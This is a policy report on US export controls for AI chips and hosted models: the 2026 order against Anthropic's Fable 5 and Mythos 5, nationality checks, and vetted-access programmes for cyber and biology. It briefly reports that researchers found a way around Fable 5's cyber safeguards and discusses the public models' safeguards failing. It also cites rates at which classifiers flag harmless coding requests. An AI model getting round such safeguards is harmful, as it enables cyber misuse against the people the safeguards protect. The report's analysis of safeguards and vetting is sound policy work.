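CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China. One way to do this is to time a message. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there takes at least

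2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds.

If the reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within about 300 km of Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may just be congested.

This would have helped in the Supermicro case, because a replica with a real serial number stuck to it can't sign anything. It would have helped less with Megaspeed if the missing chips were still in boxes, because an unplugged chip can't respond either. BIS would need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as a visit after 60 days without a reply. Timing wouldn't detect illegal rentals, because a chip in Johor passes the test whoever is using it. It also wouldn't recover the chips already in China.

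BIS could already require location verification as a condition of export licences, according to CNAS. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would make it compulsory for restricted chips within six months of becoming law. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that their chips had been diverted.

Nvidia objects to building controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The location check CNAS proposes seems to require neither, since the chip's owner can run the software and see what it sends, and nobody gains the power to turn the chip off. But foreign customers may not believe this, or may suspect that a kill switch will come next. Attackers could also target the software, because it holds a secret key and answers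 messages from outside.

Regular location checks also raise a privacy objection, because they would give the US government, or a company it can subpoena, a map of other countries' data centres. Checks based on timing can limit this by showing that a chip is somewhere near Singapore without revealing the building. But CNAS also wants exporters to notify BIS when restricted chips change hands, and the two sets of records together would reveal much more. The extra loss of privacy is probably small for companies that already give BIS their address and their customers' names to get a licence.

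An Nvidia spokesperson also told The Wire China that building data centres with smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because the systems are complex and Nvidia won't repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, agrees that rings like Hsu's can't supply the huge clusters that frontier training needs, but thinks their chips may go to research institutes or military users who need far fewer. The Supermicro case is harder to fit with Nvidia's argument, because buyers are unlikely to spend $2.5 billion on equipment that doesn't work.

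### Paying informants and sending inspectors

Operation Gatekeeper succeeded because of a tip. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart". A bill introduced by senators from both parties in April 2025 would pay such informants. CNAS suggests copying the US financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion.

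Smuggling rings seem vulnerable to informants seeking rewards. Gong allegedly directed the relabelling in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have sent BIS a screenshot. But a share of the penalty is worth little when the culprit is a shell company with no assets, so rewards paid that way would work best against manufacturers and large cloud companies. Congress could solve this problem by offering fixed sums or a share of the seized chips' value instead.

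More inspectors would also help, and BIS may not need many. If foreign data centres hold 200,000 eight-chip servers and an inspector can check 50 a day for 200 days a year, twenty inspectors could check every server once a year. These numbers are invented, and travel, paperwork and uncooperative governments would increase how many are needed, perhaps several times over. Inspectors would have to turn the servers on, since some might be replicas. BIS could probably pay for the inspectors with a small part of the increase the White House requested.

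## Can access to a hosted model be limited by nationality?

The company that runs a hosted model can usually tell which country a user is in and, with more work, who owns a business customer, but it rarely knows anyone's nationality. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could obey only by blocking Americans too.

### What companies check already

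Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the countries where people may use their models, and neither list includes China or Russia. To apply such a list, a provider can estimate a user's location by comparing their internet address with the country of their phone number and bank card. Software runs these checks automatically, but people can get round them by routing their traffic through another country. The checks also detect only location, not nationality, so they may admit a Chinese tourist in Rome and block an American consultant in Shanghai.

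In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Like the US chip rules, this is meant to stop a Chinese company from getting access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic therefore has to know who owns a customer and how to count indirect ownership. If a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Berlin software firm, multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36 per cent of the Berlin firm, which is under the limit. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the Berlin firm, so a test based on control at each step would exclude the Berlin firm.

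A provider can afford that research for a customer about to sign a large contract, but for a start-up that pays $40 a month by card, it would cost more than the account brings in.

Nationality is even harder to check, because the provider can't learn it from an internet address or a company register. It needs a document from each person, and one document may not be enough. US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so someone with an Indian passport may be allowed access if they also have a green card.

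### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The main instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that until further notice Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That covered a researcher in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

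The same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The administration acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity uses. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could already do what the researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

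After two weeks of talks, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, which let a list of named organisations use the model without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so an Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 only if they worked for one of them. Anthropic could apply this test much more easily than a nationality test, because it knows which organisations it has contracts with.

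On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

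None of this helped Anthropic tell a foreign user from an American one. The government had demanded a limit by nationality but accepted stronger safeguards for all users instead. Officials were probably worried about the safeguards all along and used export controls because those were the quickest legal tool they had. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the order restricted users by citizenship.

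### A private letter with immediate effect

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement applies immediately, without prior public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), written by lawyers, explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually named particular customers, and public rules often followed. The lawyers knew of no earlier letter as broad as the one sent to Anthropic.

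BIS can also issue these letters with little consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

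The regulation Lutnick cited covers only a few countries, but his order restricts citizens of every foreign country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. One defence of the wider order is that a Russian agent could sign up by pretending to be in Germany, but the agent could also pretend to be in Ohio. Anthropic already excluded users who were openly in China or Russia.

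Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony covered "is informed" letters in general, so it didn't settle whether an order that also relies on the emerging technology power requires additional process.

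### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a student in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question. The model runs on a server in Virginia and sends text back to her. If she moves to Boston and asks the same question, nothing leaves the United States. To require a licence in both cases, the Commerce Department has to show that she received something the law controls.

Limiting access for the student in Boston requires the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an American engineer in Texas who shows a French colleague there the plans for a controlled machine has exported them to France.

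The dispute is mostly over the word "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS said that merely seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release. It also said that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The student never sees Fable 5's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic released the model to her.

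BIS's opinions on cloud services also count against the department. The bureau issued them in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's summary in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company that let foreigners use software on its American server wasn't exporting the software, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A hosted model fits that description closely. The November 2026 rule on renting chips narrowed the bureau's position without abandoning it. The rule restricts what foreign data centres may do with advanced chips, so it doesn't apply to someone in Lyon who uses a model hosted in Virginia.

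The Commerce Department's best reply is that a customer who distills a model, copying its abilities from its answers, has in effect received the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers copy its models this way. Harvard Law Review counters that distillation is like reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers shouldn't count as a release of the model just because someone could use them to distill it.

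The comparison isn't perfect, since the regulations explicitly exclude object code and don't mention distillation. Even if the Commerce Department is right about distillation, its argument applies to a customer who sends prompts on an industrial scale and doesn't justify requiring a licence for a student who wants help with a spreadsheet.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests avoiding the problem by distinguishing between a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff and not its users. Such controls might also bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

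The government has a stronger case for controlling the model's answers. US export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user instructions for building such software, those instructions might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released them to that user.

This theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He restricted the models as a whole and didn't say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, and Harvard Law Review points out that answers the model hasn't written yet may be no more than "potential access". Rozenshtein himself thinks a ban on all foreign use would need the preventive argument that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous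 answers. The legal question would then depend on how reliable the filters were, which Anthropic and the government also disagreed about.

The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but its sanctions powers may not let it restrict access to a chatbot. The statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

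A court nearly had to decide some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The company's central claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

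Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, its law firm announced in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court has ruled on whether using a hosted model can be an export. The government could avoid a ruling again by keeping its next order similarly short, because customers who sue will usually lose interest once they have the model back.

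The uncertainty may not weaken such orders much in practice. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government but complied the same evening. Refusing would have meant risking prosecution to test a legal argument. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers had now learned his bureau could restrict their models if they didn't follow the government's voluntary process for new releases.

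### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Congress could settle much of the argument by changing the law. The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the House passed on 12 January 2026 would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

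The bill's definition depends on the distance between the user and the item, and doesn't mention the border. It would cover a French student using a Virginia server from Boston as well as one using it from Lyon, without anyone having to argue about deemed exports or releases. The Commerce Department would still have to treat the model as a controlled item, which Mayer Brown says it had never done before June 2026. The bill also covers "negligent" access, though prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction would still have to prove the same guilty state of mind as now. A provider that never asked its users' nationality might therefore face civil penalties, depending on what checks the department came to expect.

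The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill there in August 2026.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department doesn't yet have this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end a dispute about whether it already exists.

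### What it would take to check everyone

The June order took effect within hours because every request to Fable 5 passed through systems that Anthropic controlled or could have switched off. Enforcement was almost perfect at keeping foreign nationals away from the two models. But the order was supposed to leave Americans with access, and for two weeks none of Anthropic's customers could use either model.

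Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each of its American users to keep them. A typical online check compares a photograph of a document with a short video of the person's face. Most driving licences wouldn't be enough, because foreign residents can get them too. A passport would be enough, but many Americans don't have one. They would have to find a birth certificate or naturalisation papers and link them to their faces in some other way.

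Even a good check makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 20 million people in the United States apply, and 2 million of them are foreign persons. If the check wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the people who qualify and wrongly accepts 3 per cent of those who don't, the results are

18,000,000 × 0.02 = 360,000 lawful users refused, and

2,000,000 × 0.03 = 60,000 foreign persons admitted.

Suppose also that one application in twenty needs a human reviewer for five minutes. The reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or two weeks of work for a thousand people. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, Anthropic would have spent most of the time the order was in effect clearing the queue.

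Business customers are harder to check than individuals. Many use the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic sees which company's account sent a request, but not which employee was behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns customers to look for foreign staff and contractors who use the model indirectly, through internal tools or AI agents that work on their own. If a Canadian employee of a New York bank set up an agent to check the bank's code overnight and an American read the results, the bank would have to decide whose nationality counts. A shop with a Fable 5 chatbot on its website would have to ask every visitor for a passport or take the chatbot down.

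Some organisations limit access by nationality. American defence contractors restrict certain files to citizens and permanent residents, and cloud companies sell them separate systems for this purpose. The contractors know who their employees are and can spend weeks checking them before granting access. Anthropic could probably have done the same for Mythos 5, which it had given to a limited number of vetted organisations. It would have been much less likely to succeed with Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

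Lawful users would also lose privacy. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If it also held their passports, a hacker or a government with a court order could connect a named person to everything they asked the model in the past month. Anthropic could reduce this risk by paying an outside firm to check each passport, report only whether the person qualifies, and delete the copy. Users would then have to trust that firm, and many would still dislike having to identify themselves to use a chatbot.

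Nationality is a poor guide to which users are most dangerous, which makes the burdens of these checks harder to justify. An American criminal would pass them, and the technique that prompted the order would work just as well for him as for a foreigner. A foreign intelligence service could pay an American to open an account. Meanwhile, a hospital in Toronto would lose a tool for finding flaws in its own network.

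## Can developers and governments tell which customers to trust?

Developers can usually find out who an applicant is and whether they work in security or biology, but not what they will do with the model. Any check therefore lets in some harmful users and turns away some honest ones. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in who gets the most capable models, but by mid-October it hadn't published its rules.

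### Applying for cyber access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and soon added stricter levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now calls the programme Daybreak Access. Approved users in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals on security work from the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They need the upper tier, Daybreak Red, to get fewer refusals from the stronger GPT-6 Astra. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and works only from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed.

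Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show government ID and pass the kind of identity check that banks use. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device the account's owner uses to prove they are present. Nobody can copy the secret stored on the key, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. But the owner can still lend someone the key or type in a friend's requests.

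Organisations sign a contract with OpenAI that limits them to defensive and authorised security work by their own staff. They can't share or sell their access, and they must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund. An individual can lose approval by turning off the required security settings.

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation. In April it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it invited about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a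 major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 6 October Anthropic opened its newer Mythos models to applicants through three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
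| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A security testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither can offer certified testers and evidence of recent work instead. Applicants also have to attest to their own security measures, which for the upper two tiers include background checks on staff. Anthropic can see some of the relevant settings in its own systems, but it seems to rely largely on the employer's word for the background checks.

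As with Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default and has people review requests that its software flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. If an organisation adds too many users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose their special access until it removes the extra users.

These checks are much looser than the original checks. In April only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. By late 2026 a freelance bug hunter could apply for access and hope for an answer in two days, though they would face more safeguards than a professional attack team.

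### Stricter conditions for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations only. An applicant must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. It must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on staff who might misuse their access, and a named person who monitors the programme. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can then suspend access, as it can in the cyber programme.

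Approval gives the organisation access to OpenAI's ordinary models for legitimate life sciences work. A more capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has its own programme, whose first customers included Amgen and Moderna. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserves the model for organisations that work to improve health, do legitimate research and have strong security.

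Anthropic's public Fable models don't help with professional biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that they pass such requests to its less capable Opus models. Scientists who need more help can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved scientists can use the Mythos models for research biology, with the other safeguards still on.

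An interest in viruses is not enough to gain access to either company's programme. This caution makes sense because a mistake in biology could be much harder to contain than one in cybersecurity.

### What happens to 10,000 applications

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them mean harm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The checks catch 90 per cent of the harmful applicants and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the others:

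100 × 0.10 = 10 harmful users admitted, and

9,900 × 0.02 = 198 honest users refused.

The programme therefore refuses 288 people, about two-thirds of whom are honest. This happens despite fairly accurate checks because honest applicants greatly outnumber harmful ones.

Whether ten is too many depends on how much damage each can do. Suppose each does $2 million of damage with the model before the developer closes the account, while each of the 9,702 honest users prevents $10,000 of damage on average. The programme then causes $20 million of damage and prevents about $97 million, so it's worth running.

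A biology programme could have the same error rates and be a terrible idea. If each harmful user had a one in a thousand chance of causing a $100 billion epidemic, the expected damage from ten of them would be

10 × 0.001 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

Even one harmful user would cost $100 million on average, slightly more than the value of all the honest users' work. The developer would have to restrict the model further or catch misuse much earlier.

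Stricter checks would keep out more harmful users, but they would also turn away more honest ones. Suppose the developer catches 99 per cent of harmful applicants but refuses 10 per cent of honest ones. It would then admit one harmful user instead of ten, and refuse 990 honest users instead of 198. On the cyber figures, this would prevent $18 million of damage and give up about $8 million of protection, so the stricter checks would be worthwhile. If each harmful user did only $500,000 of damage, the checks would prevent $4.5 million of damage, which is less than the protection lost.

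Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If every refused applicant in the first example did so and the second check were independent of the first, only about four honest applicants would still be left out, but nine more harmful ones would get in, nearly doubling the number of harmful users. In practice the checks wouldn't be independent, because Anthropic could compare the two applications and a bad forgery would probably fail twice.

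The checks can also fail. OpenAI says it found a technical error in its verification process for Daybreak Blue. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts or say whether anyone had misused them.

### Trusted organisations have employees

A developer that checks an organisation learns little about each person who will use its account. Suppose a developer approves 400 organisations, all of them honest, with 25 users each, or 10,000 people in total. If one person in a thousand misuses the access in a given year, there will be ten harmful users, as many as in the first example.

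Some employees of an approved customer might be selling access, and others might be angry with their employer or in debt. An employer's background check can catch people with a record, but not someone who first decides to misuse their access after the check. Seniority doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either. Prosecutors allege that a Supermicro co-founder helped divert the company's servers to China.

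Access can also leak through outside contractors. Anthropic tells organisations that use outside testing firms to have those firms apply for access themselves. A firm that wants to use the model for its clients also needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may not type requests into the model or see its raw answers. These rules limit how many people have direct access, provided customers follow them.

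Developers also give access to outside researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven kinds of security risk from this access. These include stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, such as when a researcher changes jobs but the old login still works. They recommend giving each tester only the access the work requires, and only for a limited time. The same precautions would suit ordinary customers, who are less likely to have access to a model's internals but are far more numerous.

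A developer needs records to find out whether an insider has misused a model. Anthropic has made a trade-off in favour of privacy. Customers with an existing exemption from data retention can use the cyber programme without Anthropic keeping their conversations. The company is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's cloud infrastructure, where software checks it for misuse. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review.

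Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this arrangement, since their requests may contain patients' records or details of unfixed flaws. But if the person misusing the model works in the security team, the warning may go to a colleague. The arrangement would be safer if a separate department reviewed the warnings and Anthropic could see that someone had dealt with each one.

OpenAI's cyber contract gives most customers a financial reason to watch their staff, because they must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares vetting by AI companies with the identity checks that US banks must carry out. US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with the money, and a bank couldn't avoid liability by choosing not to investigate.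 OpenAI's contract instead shifts much of the liability to the customer. That may make customers more careful, but it weakens OpenAI's incentive to refuse doubtful ones.

### The public has the same model

Someone who fails the checks can use the public model, Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model still differs from Fable 5.2 only in its safeguards. If Fable 5.2's safeguards fail, members of the public can use the restricted abilities without applying for access.

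If 20 of the 100 people who mean harm in the earlier example can get round the public model's safeguards, they don't need to apply for vetted access, and stricter vetting won't stop them. The developer would do better to spend its next million dollars on the safeguards than on identity checks.

Anthropic quickly became confident in its safeguards. In April, it considered no existing safeguards good enough to release a Mythos model to the public. About two months later, it released Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. Three days after the release, the government suspended foreign access over a reported weakness.

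Anthropic has since improved the safeguards and also relaxed them. Fable 5.1, released in September, can look for software flaws but not write the code to exploit them. Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards interrupt programmers about 60 per cent less often per session than those on Fable 5. Two outside organisations tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a bypass it would class as critical. This is encouraging, but a test can show only that particular people found no such bypass in the time they had.

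Developers can also give customers the results of a restricted model without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. This makes vetting less important, because a malicious customer gets much less than they would from direct access. A list of flaws could still help an attacker if the code belonged to someone else, so Anthropic limits the product to code that the customer owns.

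### From company lists to government lists

Until June 2026, developers chose their own trusted customers. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under that part of the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

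OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model to about 20 customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI's announcement made a slightly weaker claim, that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

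Later that month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. One of the two said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies got new models. But a White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that officials don't "provide approvals for AI releases".

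The official may be right about the law, since the executive order created no licence. But a company that had just watched the government shut down a rival's two best models would find it hard to refuse a request. The government's role in the GPT-5.6 release was in practice very close to approval, since it asked for a delay, knew who the early customers were, and then reportedly cleared the wider release.

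The evidence on Gold Eagle is thinner. Anthropic, which had supported Gold Eagle, described it in August as an effort to coordinate the repair of software flaws, not as a body that picks customers. It could be both, because officials who coordinate repairs need to know which companies have the models that find the flaws.

Companies that want to join the White House's list of "trusted partners" for AI have had trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the programme in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on 13 October. His open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

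Anthropic's latest rules, which cover the Mythos 5.2 model it released in November, suggest that the government now has a narrower role than CNBC's sources expected. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in collaboration with the US government", but mentions no such review for the two lower tiers. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without new approval for current models. So officials seem to help choose the few organisations that test power grids and payment systems, while Anthropic decides on the rest.

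### Who should do the vetting?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared seven American regimes that make companies meet security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a good regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. The study was about making AI developers protect their own systems, but the same four things matter when developers vet customers.

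The RAND researchers expect self-regulation to be the weakest approach, because companies adopt only the measures they want. It has a big advantage for vetting, because the developer already sees its customers' requests. But the developer also earns money from each customer it approves, and no outsider counts its mistakes. OpenAI's verification error, for example, became public because OpenAI disclosed it.

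Governments could identify some untrustworthy applicants better than developers can. An intelligence agency may know that a small consultancy in Cyprus is a front for a foreign army, which Anthropic would be unlikely to learn from a business registration number. RAND rates government-enforced standards highest for both security and compliance, but also rates them as the most burdensome for companies.

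The current White House arrangement lacks most of the features that earned that rating. RAND's version would rest on a law passed by Congress, with audits, inspections and penalties scaled to the offence. The researchers also found that openness makes companies more likely to see a regime as legitimate and to comply. The White House framework is unpublished, so companies can't comply with it, and a customer left off the list has no obvious way to appeal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the GPT-5.6 release involved no law, process or oversight.

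Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the objection would apply to any president. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for refusals would address much of this concern, though officials would need to withhold some intelligence.

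Third, an independent body could certify customers. RAND expects certification run by the AI industry to be fairly weak, because an organisation that depends on voluntary members can't be very strict with them. Certifying customers might work better, since a customer has a strong reason to join if it can't get the model without certification. A hospital could also apply once and show the same certificate to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

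Anthropic already relies on outside certificates, including accreditations for security testers, for part of its Red Team checks. But these certificates mostly show that a firm is competent, and a competent attacker is especially dangerous to admit. A certifier for AI access would also have to check each firm's ownership, clients and staff, and visit some of the firms.

It would probably be best for an independent certifier to do the routine checks, the government to warn the certifier about particular applicants, and developers to monitor what customers do once they have access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right place for work like Project Glasswing, though it didn't propose that the body should choose customers.

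### Small firms and foreign defenders

Large companies have an advantage in these programmes. Anthropic's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, and in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI says it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A two-person testing firm that opened six months ago would struggle to get Red Team Access, which requires a firm to have been registered for at least a year unless it has an accreditation or a published find. It would also have to pay for background checks and have its testers work on devices the firm controls. Meanwhile, a larger competitor with access could find flaws faster and take its clients.

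The developers reply that small organisations benefit even if they never use the model. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a web browser and the maker fixes it, a village clinic that uses the browser is safer too. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Individuals and small teams can apply for Defense Access.

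That is a good reply for widely used software. It doesn't help the clinic whose booking system a local programmer wrote in 2009, because no Glasswing partner will ever look at that system. The scanning product might help, but at launch Anthropic offered it with Mythos 5 only to customers on its plan for large organisations.

Foreign defenders have a stronger complaint, because the US government can exclude them however careful they are. The partners Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. But after the June order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to American ones. The order didn't cover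 the older Mythos Preview, so foreign partners may have kept access to that model.

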